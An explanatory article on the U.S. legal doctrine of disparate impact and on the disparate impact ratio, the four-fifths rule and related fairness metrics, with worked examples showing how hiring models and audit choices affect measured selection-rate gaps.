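# The disparate impact ratio, the four-fifths rule and the p%-rule as measures of fairness in automated decisions

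## What is disparate impact, and how can an automated decision cause it?

The disparate impact ratio compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision, such as a job offer or a loan. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable decision, and the ratio is one group's rate divided by the other's. If an employer hires 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the ratio is 0.6. Employment guidelines that United States agencies adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign, and machine-learning researchers later turned that threshold into an adjustable requirement, the p%-rule. Programmers have built the four-fifths threshold into popular software for checking AI systems. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to this because disparate impact is also the name of a legal doctrine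 that covers much more than a ratio.

A neutral practice has a disparate impact when it falls harder on a group protected by law, such as one defined by race or sex. Disparate treatment, the more familiar kind of discrimination, means treating people differently because of such a trait. Suppose a delivery company has applications for driving jobs from 100 men and 100 women. If the manager rejects the women because they are women, that is disparate treatment. If the manager instead asks every applicant to lift a 40-kilogram box and hires whoever can do it, and 80 of the men and 40 of the women succeed, the test has a disparate impact because it shuts out women at three times the rate of men. It can be unlawful even if the manager never meant to keep women out, unless the company can justify the test. The company probably can if its drivers carry such boxes all day, but probably can't if they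 deliver letters.

In a 2021 case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ban on job discrimination, won relief for women whom a trucking company had turned away because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to driving a truck, and many of the women had already done the work successfully. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, describes the case in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026).

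### Griggs v. Duke Power

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It was unclear whether the ban covered neutral rules until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The case concerned a power station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly kept Black workers in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. When it ended that policy, it began requiring a high-school diploma for transfers out of Labor. White employees had faced a diploma rule for most of the better departments since 1955. On the day Title VII took effect, the company also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work anywhere but Labor. The pass marks were near the national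 median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

Thirteen of the Black employees sued. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind the diploma and test requirements, and the appeals court held that the requirements were therefore lawful. The Supreme Court left that finding in place but reversed the decision. It reasoned that good intentions do not make requirements lawful if they act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements predicted job performance. A vice president testified that the company thought they would improve the workforce in general. White employees without diplomas who had been hired before the rule continued to do their jobs well and win promotions.

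The statistics in *Griggs* are thin by later standards. The Court cited the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. It also cited a different EEOC case, in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two used at Duke Power. Neither pair of figures covers the people who applied for jobs or transfers at the plant. The Court decided the case on the lack of a connection between the requirements and the work. It added that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified people because of their minority origins.

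### The three steps

Title VII did not mention disparate impact by name until 1991. Two years earlier, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, the U.S. Supreme Court had made disparate impact cases harder to win. An employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers then had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress overrode that part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote each side's burden of proof into the statute, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*.

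The person complaining must first show that a particular practice of the employer causes a disparate impact. An imbalance in the workforce is not enough. In *Wards Cove*, workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed to the high share of nonwhite workers in cannery jobs and the low share in better ones, but the Court required them to identify the hiring practice that produced the difference. Congress kept that requirement in 1991, though it let courts treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. If the effects of a hiring model's inputs cannot be separated, the model seems to fit this exception, although Congress wrote it long before employers had such models.

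The employer can then raise the business necessity defence, which requires it to demonstrate that the practice is job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. Duke Power lost because it could not show this. The delivery company wins on this defence if its drivers do lift 40-kilogram boxes. An employer cannot use the defence to excuse intentional discrimination.

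In the last step, the person complaining may challenge even a justified practice by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. If the employer refuses to adopt it, the employer loses. The delivery company, for example, might have to explain why it doesn't buy trolleys. Lending has a similar step for statistical models. Watkins and colleagues write that regulators may ask a bank for evidence that it chose the least discriminatory of the models that would serve its business well enough.

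The disparate impact ratio can help only with the first of these steps. In the lifting test, it is 40% divided by 80%, or 0.5. It would be 0.5 whether the drivers carried boxes or letters, and whether or not anyone had suggested using trolleys. Even for the first step, the ratio is not enough, because it describes a difference in outcomes and the law also requires identifying the practice that caused it. Courts have other statistical tools for measuring the difference.

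How demanding the steps should be is disputed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's reading of the doctrine is unconstitutional. It argues that an employer who fears being sued over unequal results will start making decisions by race to even them out. Its leading example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself disparate treatment, because the department lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise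 have been liable for disparate impact.

The Office of Legal Counsel would therefore make the first and third steps harder for the person complaining and the second much easier for the employer. A practice would only need to be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Courts would presume that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, among other things, are job related.

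That presumption is hard to reconcile with the statute, which tells the employer to demonstrate job-relatedness. It is even harder to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the employer failed to justify a diploma requirement and two aptitude tests. In a reply whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that Title VII has never required racial proportionality and that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They add that such opinions do not bind anyone outside the executive branch. The opinion also does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). A rejected applicant can therefore still go to court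 and argue the three steps as Congress wrote them, but is less likely to get help from the federal government.

### How a model produces unequal rates

Many automated systems give each person a score rather than a yes or no. The score estimates something like the chance of doing a job well, and somebody picks a cut-off at or above which the decision is favourable. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who score at or above the cut-off. Its base rate is the share who truly have the outcome the score is meant to predict, for instance those who would do the job well or repay the loan. Anyone with the records can count selection rates, but base rates in hiring are mostly guesswork because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

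Suppose the delivery company drops its lifting test and buys a model that scores applications from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of 70. One input is whether the applicant has worked for five years without a break. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume this input alone determines the score, with 80 points for an unbroken record and 60 for a gap. If 75 of the 100 men and 45 of the 100 women have an unbroken record, perhaps because more of the women took time off to raise children, the selection rates are 75% and 45%. The rates differ even though the developers left sex out of the data, because having an unbroken record correlates with sex.

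A little notation makes the general point. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Constraints*, write $x$ for the ordinary features of a person, $z$ for the sensitive one (here, sex) and $\hat{y}$ for the model's decision. A model is free of disparate treatment, in their sense, if knowing $z$ adds nothing once $x$ is known:

$$P(\hat{y} \mid x, z) = P(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

It is free of disparate impact if the selection rates are equal:

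$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=0) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=1)$$

(This second definition is much stricter than the law, which asks about causes and justifications as well.) Leaving $z$ out of the model secures the first equation. The selection rate of a group is then

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z) = \sum_x P(\hat{y}=1 \mid x)\,P(x \mid z)$$

The first factor in the sum is the model's rule, which is the same for everyone. The second is how common each combination of features is within the group, which can differ between men and women regardless of the model. The selection rates are equal only if the groups have similar features or if the differences happen to cancel. Removing one feature that contributes to the gap may not help much, since other entries in an application, such as part-time work and choice of college course, can carry some of the same information.

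Whether selection rates of 75% for men and 45% for women reflect a bad model depends on the base rates, meaning the share of each group who would do the job well. If 60% of the men and 60% of the women would do the job well, the model must be turning away at least 15 capable women and hiring at least 15 men who will struggle. But if the true figures were 75% and 45%, a model that made no mistakes would produce the same selection rates, and therefore the same ratio of 0.6.

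Equal rates and equal treatment can also conflict. Zafar and colleagues illustrate this with an invented police system that decides which of three men and three women to stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. One version ignores gender and stops anyone who has a suspicious bulge in their clothing or is near a crime scene. It stops all three men but only two of the women, because the third woman has neither feature. Another version stops two men and two women, but it does so by stopping a man and letting go a woman whose other recorded features are identical to his. The example doesn't show how often real systems face this choice, but it does show that ignoring a trait and equalising the rates are separate goals. In hiring, Title VII prohibits the most direct ways of equalising rates, which are adjusting scores on employment-related tests by race or sex and setting different cut-offs for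 different groups.

A decision-maker can also choose a correlated feature in order to discriminate. A lender who wants to avoid Black customers can refuse everyone from certain neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Zafar and colleagues note that the law counts this as disparate treatment even though the rule does not use race. The same rule could therefore be disparate treatment or disparate impact, depending on why someone wrote it. Because intent is hard to detect, some legal scholars see disparate impact as the more practical way to catch intentional discrimination.

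Unequal rates can also come from the training data. Developers train a model on past examples, each labelled with the answer they want the model to reproduce. Ideally, a hiring model's labels would record whether each person did the job well, but companies' labels usually record something closer to whether a manager hired them. If managers used to turn down capable women, the data records those refusals as correct answers, and training pushes the model towards whatever features best reproduce them. Deleting the column for sex doesn't change the labels. Testing the model for accuracy may not expose the problem, because the test usually compares its output with more decisions by the same managers. Zafar and colleagues single out recruiting and lending as fields where this is a particular worry, because it is so hard to tell which past decisions were right.

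Until 1965, Duke Power's personnel files contained no example of a Black employee in any of the company's four better departments. A model trained on those files with race removed, to predict who belonged in those departments, would probably have given weight to a diploma or to the name of a segregated school.

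## What does the disparate impact ratio measure, and how is it calculated?

Calculating a disparate impact ratio takes only four counts, two for each group. If $n_a$ people from group $a$ apply and $s_a$ of them get the favourable decision, the group's selection rate is $r_a = s_a/n_a$, and its ratio to group $b$ is

$$\frac{r_a}{r_b} = \frac{s_a/n_a}{s_b/n_b} = \frac{P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=a)}{P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=b)}$$

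A ratio of 1 means that the two selection rates are equal, a condition called demographic parity. The formula uses only each applicant's group and the decision they received, so an employer who picks the best candidates from each group and one who picks at random can have the same ratio. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) calls measures of this sort absolute. Conditional measures exclude any part of the gap that a legitimate factor, such as education, can explain.

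Researchers in personnel selection use the ratio as an effect size, meaning a number for how large a difference is, as opposed to how likely it is to be chance. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on it for that reason, since with thousands of applicants even minor differences are statistically significant. (The paper shortens "adverse impact ratio" to "AI ratio", which has nothing to do with artificial intelligence.)

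### The reference group

Whoever calculates the ratio has to decide which group's rate is the denominator and, if there are more than two groups, which ones to compare.

The version that spread through machine learning comes from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They put the protected group on top and the majority group, $z=1$, on the bottom. In their definition, a data set has disparate impact if

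$$\frac{P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=0)}{P(\hat{y}=1 \mid z=1)} \le 0.8$$

If there are several groups, the ratio compares each one with the majority. A group that does better than the majority has a ratio above 1 and passes, however large the gap.

Watkins and colleagues object that the majority is not always the group that does best. One remedy they consider is to take the smaller of the ratio and its inverse:

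$$\min\left(\frac{r_a}{r_b}, \frac{r_b}{r_a}\right)$$

It then makes no difference which group goes on the bottom. Requiring this number to be at least 0.8 is the same as requiring the plain ratio to lie between 0.8 and 1/0.8, or 1.25. (Their preprint misprints the upper bound as 1/(1 − 0.8), which would be 5.)

Regulators use a third version. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the employment guidelines of 1978. Their text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) compares each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate:

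$$\frac{r_a}{\max_b r_b}$$

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) prescribes the same formula for the yearly bias audits that the city requires of automated hiring tools. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of questions and answers about the 1978 text, gives an example in which an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other groups' rates by the white rate gives 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and only 0.75 indicates adverse impact. The Hispanic ratio does not, because it is exactly four-fifths and the rule applies only to ratios below that. It would count as disparate impact under the definition by Feldman and colleagues, which includes ratios of exactly 0.8.

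The choice of version can matter a great deal. Suppose 400 people from four groups apply for the same job, and group A is the largest:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to A | Smaller of that ratio and its inverse | Ratio to the highest rate (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| B | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| C | 80 | 30 | 37.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
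| D | 20 | 13 | 65% | 1.30 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The decisions are the same in every column. With A as the reference group, only C fails. The symmetric version also flags the comparison between A and D, in which A has the lower rate. With D as the reference group, A, B and C all fail, and together they make up 95% of the applicants.

An employer who wants a single number for all four groups has to choose which groups to compare and how to combine the results. Žliobaitė lists three ways to compare them: take every pair of groups (six pairs here), compare each group with everyone else, or compare each group with one reference group. The employer can then report the worst result or an average weighted by group size. In the last column of the table, the worst ratio is 0.58 and the weighted average is 0.72. After talking to legal experts, Žliobaitė recommends reporting the worst. That seems right if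 the purpose is to find a group that needs attention, because a weighted average can look acceptable when the groups that do badly are small.

### When a small group sets the benchmark

Group D has only 20 applicants. If the employer had selected 11 of them instead of 13, D's rate would have been 55%, and the ratios for A and B would have been 0.91 and 0.82. Two decisions about members of D therefore determine whether A and B, which together contain 300 people, fail the test. Small groups are especially likely to become the benchmark by chance, because one or two decisions change their rates a lot and the formula divides by the highest rate.

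The Uniform Guidelines deal with part of this problem by leaving out very small groups. Under their record-keeping section, *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2016), employers should check for adverse impact at least once a year for each group that makes up at least 2% of the labour force in the area or 2% of the relevant workforce. For hiring, the EEOC adds any group that makes up more than 2% of the applicants. D makes up 5% of the applicants, so it stays in and the other three groups still fail. If there had been 2,000 applicants, D's 20 people would have made up 1%, and the employer could have left D out, provided it also made up less than 2% of the local labour force and of the relevant workforce.

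New York's rule lets auditors leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. A percentage is a crude way to exclude unreliable rates, because 2% may be three or four people in a small pool and thousands in a very large one. In one of the city's own examples, four of the 168 applicants are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the total, so the auditor must include them. Three of the four score above the median, a rate of 75%, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate of any category. White men's rate is 35%, so their ratio is 0.47. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100% and the ratio for white men would have been 0.35.

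Leaving out a small group can also hide a disadvantage to that group. In another of the city's examples, a tool screens the résumés of 2,571 people, and the only category with a ratio below 0.8 is Native American women. The tool selects 7 of the 17, or 41.2%, compared with 52.2% of white men, for a ratio of 0.79. Since these women are less than 1% of the total, the auditor may omit their ratio. The employer must still publish their number and selection rate, along with the auditor's reason for omitting the ratio.

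Those 17 women form a category only because New York requires comparisons for combinations of sex and race, which the EEOC does not. The EEOC reasons that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any sex or race is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. That may often be true, but it is not guaranteed. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply, and the employer selects 50, 30, 30 and 50 of them respectively. Men and women both have a selection rate of 40%, and so do white and Black applicants. The ratio is therefore 1 for both sex and race, but white women and Black men are selected at 0.6 times the rate of white men and Black women.

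### Selections or rejections

If 98% of one group and 95% of another pass a test, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.97, which looks close to equal. But in the same results, the failure rates are 2% and 5%, so members of the second group are two and a half times as likely to fail.

The EEOC discusses a similar case, in which an employer turns away anyone with an arrest record. It assumes, for illustration, that the policy would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people nationwide and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.94 is well above four-fifths. The agencies would still treat the policy as having an adverse impact, because the figures come from a large sample and Hispanic people are 2.5 times as likely to be disqualified.

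A group with a selection rate of at least 80% always passes the four-fifths rule, because no other group's rate can exceed 100% and so the ratio can't fall below 0.8. An employer could reject 20% of one group and nobody from another without falling below the threshold. The rule is therefore a poor test of screens that most people pass, such as background checks.

Watkins and colleagues also point out that swapping the outcomes gives a different metric. In one place they mistakenly describe the new value as the reciprocal of the old one, but the reciprocal of 0.97 is 1.03, not 2.5. Swapping the outcomes does give the reciprocal of the odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of selection (the number selected divided by the number rejected) by the other group's.

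The choice of outcome can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose the first selects 40% of women and 50% of men, and the second selects 90% of women and 98% of men. The second is more equal in selections, with a ratio of 0.92 against 0.80, but the first is more equal in rejections, because it rejects women at 1.2 times the rate of men and the second rejects them at five times the rate. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they can report either deaths or recoveries. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) showed that ratios for the two outcomes may support opposite conclusions about where a disparity is larger, whereas the difference in rates gives the same answer for both. If the two ratios give the same ranking, the difference and the odds ratio will too, so it is worth calculating both ratios before calling one system fairer.

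Data-mining researchers do not all compare favourable decisions. Žliobaitė gives "slift", short for selection lift, as another name for the ratio of favourable decisions, but *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) uses the word for measures that compare how often groups are denied a benefit such as credit. A slift of 1.25 could therefore describe a group that does better or one that does worse, depending on the definition.

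### Ratio or difference

The obvious alternative to dividing the selection rates is to subtract one from the other. Žliobaitė calls the result the mean difference and reports that it was the most popular measure in early work on non-discriminatory machine learning. The same difference can go with very different ratios:

| Lower selection rate | Higher selection rate | Difference | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
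|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| 45% | 50% | 5 points | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points | 0.95 | 2.00 |

In each row, a disadvantaged group of 1,000 applicants gets 50 fewer places than it would at the other group's selection rate. Only the first row fails the four-fifths rule.

Žliobaitė prefers differences to ratios because ratios quickly become extreme when favourable decisions are rare. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs and the employer hires four men and two women, the ratio is 0.5. Hiring one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.75 and reduce the difference only from 0.2 to 0.1 of a percentage point. But a difference can also make a serious disparity look trivial. If an employer selects 3% of men and 1% of women, the difference is only two percentage points, although men are three times as likely to get the job. For competitive jobs with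 many applicants, the ratio is more informative. When most people succeed, the difference is usually more informative than the ratio of selection rates, and the ratio of rejection rates may be better still.

Another option is to divide the difference in selection rates by the largest difference that the number of places allows. Žliobaitė calls this the normalised difference. Groups A and C from the earlier table had 280 applicants in total, of whom 130 were selected. If all 130 places had gone to A, its selection rate would have been 65% and C's zero. The actual gap of 12.5 percentage points is 19% of that maximum. This measure shows how large the gap is relative to what was possible, but few people outside the field would know how to interpret it.

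An auditor can report both the ratio and the difference between selection rates. The software library Fairlearn explains both measures in *Common fairness metrics* and provides a function for each. Either measure should be reported with the selection rates themselves, because they can't be calculated from the ratio alone or the difference alone.

### Which applicants, and which stage

The ratio depends on who counts as an applicant. In the delivery company's lifting test, 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women succeed, which gives a ratio of 0.5. If the advertisement mentions the 40-kilogram box, 50 of the women who would have failed might not apply. The company would then hire the same 40 women out of 50 applicants, so their selection rate would be 80% and the ratio would be 1. The EEOC partly anticipates this. It leaves people who withdraw voluntarily out of the calculation, but a standard that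 discourages one group from applying may itself need to be justified.

The ratio can also get worse when an employer recruits more widely. If the company runs a campaign that brings in another 100 women, and 20 of them can lift the box, it hires 60 women out of 200. That is 20 more than before, yet the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Under the Uniform Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations, a large difference may not count as adverse impact where special recruiting has made the pool of women or minority applicants atypical.

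Feldman and colleagues avoid choosing a comparison population by calculating the ratio only from the data set in hand. Courts sometimes look beyond that data. In an example from Watkins and colleagues, the women hired as firefighters in Brooklyn might be compared with the women living in Brooklyn or in all of New York City. Some cases have failed because the comparison population was too broad, but the Supreme Court cited figures for the general population in *Griggs*, where the census shares for finishing high school give a ratio of 0.35.

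Combining several sets of applicants can create a disparity that none of them has. Suppose a university admits 60% of applicants to one department and 20% to another, with the same rates for men and women. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the first and 20 men and 80 women to the second, it admits 52 of the 100 men and 28 of the 100 women. The ratio is 1 in each department but 0.54 overall. Something similar happened in graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. According to Fairlearn, men were more likely than women to get in overall, although only four of 85 departments showed bias against women and six showed bias against men. Women had tended to apply to the more competitive departments.

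The Uniform Guidelines reduce this risk in hiring by calling for a separate calculation for each job. New York lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so the published ratio may differ from the ratio at any one employer.

Most employers also select in stages, for example with a résumé screen, a test and an interview. If $r_{a,k}$ is the share of group $a$ who pass stage $k$ among those who reach it, a group's overall selection rate is the product of its rates at each stage. The ratios therefore multiply too:

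$$\frac{r_a}{r_b} = \frac{r_{a,1}}{r_{b,1}} \times \frac{r_{a,2}}{r_{b,2}} \times \cdots$$

Three stages with a ratio of 0.9 each give an overall ratio of 0.73, so a process can fail the four-fifths rule even though every stage passes. A process can also pass when one stage fails. For example, a screen with a ratio of 0.7 followed by an interview with a ratio of 1.2 gives an overall ratio of 0.84.

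Under the Uniform Guidelines, the calculation starts with the whole selection process, an approach known as the "bottom line". If the overall ratio indicates adverse impact, the employer should examine each stage. If it does not, the agencies will usually not pursue the individual stages. They make exceptions when a stage helps to perpetuate past discrimination in job assignments, or when courts have found similar requirements, such as minimum heights, unrelated to the work. The EEOC describes this approach as a decision about how to use its limited enforcement resources, not a rule of law.

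The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection requires an audit even for a tool that only screens résumés and leaves the final choice to people. The audited ratio covers only the screening step, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.95 for its tool and still hire women at half the rate of men.

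## Where does the four-fifths threshold come from, and what is its status now?

The four-fifths threshold is older than the federal guidelines that made it widely known. In 1971, California's Fair Employment Practice Commission convened a 32-member Technical Advisory Committee on Testing. The threshold appeared in the state's employee selection guidelines, published in October 1972. Federal agencies put it into section 4(D) of the Uniform Guidelines in 1978.

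It is much less clear why the threshold is 80%. The usual source for the Californian history is Daniel Biddle's handbook *Adverse Impact and Test Validation*, which came out more than thirty years after the committee met, so it is weak evidence of how the 32 people reasoned. When the federal agencies defended the rule in 1978 and 1979, they explained why they wanted a simple rule of thumb, but not why they set it at four-fifths instead of three-quarters or nine-tenths. The number is probably best treated as a convention, which can be useful for sorting cases even if nothing important changes between a ratio of 0.79 and one of 0.81.

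### How the rule became federal policy

Title VII, as passed in 1964, let employers use professionally developed ability tests that were not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". Some employers took this to cover any test written by a professional, as long as they didn't mean to exclude anyone. The EEOC rejected that reading in its 1966 guidelines, and the Department of Labor did the same for federal contractors in 1968. Both held that if a test screened out more minority applicants, the employer had to show that the test measured or predicted job performance. But the agencies later disagreed about the details, and by the end of 1976 the government had two different sets of guidelines.

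The Carter administration pushed for a single set of guidelines. More than 200 organisations and individuals commented on a draft of December 1977. The four agencies involved (the EEOC, the Departments of Justice and Labor, and the Civil Service Commission) responded to the comments in the preamble to the final text, *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*.

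Some employers and testing professionals objected to the four-fifths rule and wanted to use a test of statistical significance instead, to judge whether a difference is too large to put down to chance. Some civil rights groups also objected, because they thought the rule would permit unlawful discrimination as long as the ratio stayed above four-fifths.

The agencies told the employers that most of them hired too few people for most jobs to make statistical significance the main test. They added that courts had found adverse impact without it, in *Griggs* and other cases, and that people make many everyday decisions without it. The EEOC's later *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives a better reason. When an employer selects only a few people, even a large and real difference between groups will probably fail a significance test. If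 significance were the main test, an employer who hires ten people a year could treat groups very differently for a long time before anyone had grounds to ask about it.

The agencies answered the civil rights groups less fully. One of the questions is whether the rule means that the government will tolerate up to 20% discrimination. The agencies replied that it does not, because the rule only supports a first inference and discrimination may be present whatever the ratio. That is correct as a statement of law, but the agencies had also said that they would mostly spend their resources on employers below the threshold, so an employer just above it had less to fear from them in practice.

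### Section 4(D), clause by clause

The four-fifths rule is only the first sentence of Section 4(D), which is one paragraph long. Under the rule, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse ...", while a rate above four-fifths generally will not.

The word "generally" allows for the exceptions that follow. The sentence describes how enforcement officials will interpret an employer's figures, not what judges must conclude. The officials will generally treat a low ratio as evidence of adverse impact, but this does not establish discrimination, because the employer may be able to justify the practice. In their preamble, the agencies called the rule a practical device "to keep the attention of enforcement agencies on serious discrepancies" and said it was not a legal definition.

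The four-fifths rule nevertheless often determined whether an employer needed to pay for a validation study, which shows how a procedure relates to the job. Under section 3(A), the agencies treat a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or can justify it in some other way that the law allows. An employer whose process has no adverse impact doesn't have to validate anything.

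Psychologists objected during the comment period that this encouraged employers to use invalid procedures as long as the selection rates were close enough. The agencies reworded the passage to say that procedures should be as job-related as possible, but they kept the choice between validating a procedure and eliminating its adverse impact. Their reason was that federal law generally doesn't require evidence that a test works unless it has an adverse impact on some group. The psychologists were still right about the incentive, because an employer with a useless test and a ratio of 0.7 could satisfy the agencies by switching to another useless test with a ratio of 0.9.

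Under the second sentence of section 4(D), a ratio above four-fifths can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The arrest-record policy with a ratio of 0.94 comes under this clause. Requiring practical significance keeps a very large employer from failing over a trivial gap. A ratio above four-fifths can also indicate adverse impact if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. The agencies were thinking of employers with such a bad reputation that people from some groups saw no point in applying. Without this exception, such an employer could escape scrutiny because of its own past discrimination.

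Under the third sentence, conversely, a ratio below four-fifths may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. In one of the agencies' examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, for a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the rate would have been higher for Black applicants, at 20% compared with 18.75%. The agencies generally would not ask for a validity study when a single decision could reverse the result. They had refused to make statistical significance the main test, but it is still part of the exceptions for ratios both above and below four-fifths.

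An employer can't rely on small numbers indefinitely, because the fourth sentence lets the agencies look at results over a longer period or at results from the same procedure "in similar circumstances elsewhere". A lower rate that persists for years counts as a pattern. The agencies wrote the second option long before hiring software existed, but it seems to suit a product that many companies use in the same way. A firm with twelve applicants learns little from its own ratio and may learn more from results at the vendor's other customers.

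The last sentence allows the agencies to infer that an employer's selection process has an adverse impact if the employer has not kept the data and employs fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest.

Even a clear failure of the four-fifths test did not have to lead to enforcement. Under section 4(E), the agencies also consider the employer's general record. They said in 1979 that they would usually not start proceedings over a low ratio if the employer had employed the groups in question in line with their share of the labour force for a substantial period.

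The rule suits officials who have too few investigators to examine every employer, because it gives them a quick calculation and several reasons to overrule the result. When Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a mathematical definition, they kept the four-fifths threshold but left out the exceptions.

### The executive order of 2025

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority. As a result, agencies removed rules as well as stopping their enforcement. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, the section of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. In July 2026 the Education Department dropped its disparate impact rule, so it now counts a school policy that falls harder on one group as discrimination only if there was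 intent to discriminate, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

The rules for employment are harder to change this way, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an agency cannot repeal a statute. Congress never wrote it into Title VI, so the Justice Department could argue that its own regulations had gone further than the statute. For Title VII, the administration needed to argue that the statute is narrower than the EEOC had thought.

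### The opinion of June 2026

In February 2026, Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the disparate impact provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted them. The Office answered on 9 June that they were not, and it named the Uniform Guidelines as part of the problem.

Its reasoning starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which forbids the government to discriminate by race but does not require equal results. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law is not invalid merely because it burdens one race more than another. The government also may not force or encourage private parties to discriminate when it couldn't do so itself. These premises are fairly conventional. The argument depends on the further claim that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer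 who must defend every disparity under a demanding standard will find it safer to adjust its decisions by race. If employers respond this way, the government is causing the discrimination that the Constitution forbids.

The Supreme Court expressed a similar worry in *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case. It accepted disparate impact claims but warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions and might push defendants towards quotas.

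The Office of Legal Counsel looked for a reading of the law that would make it constitutional. On that reading, an unequal result matters because it may reveal hidden intent to discriminate. A practice that excludes one group, serves no plausible purpose and has an equally good alternative starts to look like a pretext for discrimination. The opinion relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act as imposing liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It derives the easier defence for employers and the heavier burdens for complainants from that decision. Statistics could still be used as evidence of intent.

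*Griggs* is the obvious difficulty, because Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose. The opinion responds that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs and introduced its tests on the day the law took effect. That suspicion is reasonable, but the Court did not decide the case on that ground.

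The opinion's objections to the Guidelines mostly concern validation. It counts 34 pieces of information that an employer must document for one kind of validity study, 25 for another and 19 for a third. It also objects that the Guidelines require the employer to find out which part of a selection process caused the disparity, when the statute requires the complainant to identify the practice. Finally, it argues that the Guidelines bring race into the evaluation of almost every employment practice, because an employer can't know whether a practice has an adverse impact without sorting its applicants by race and sex.

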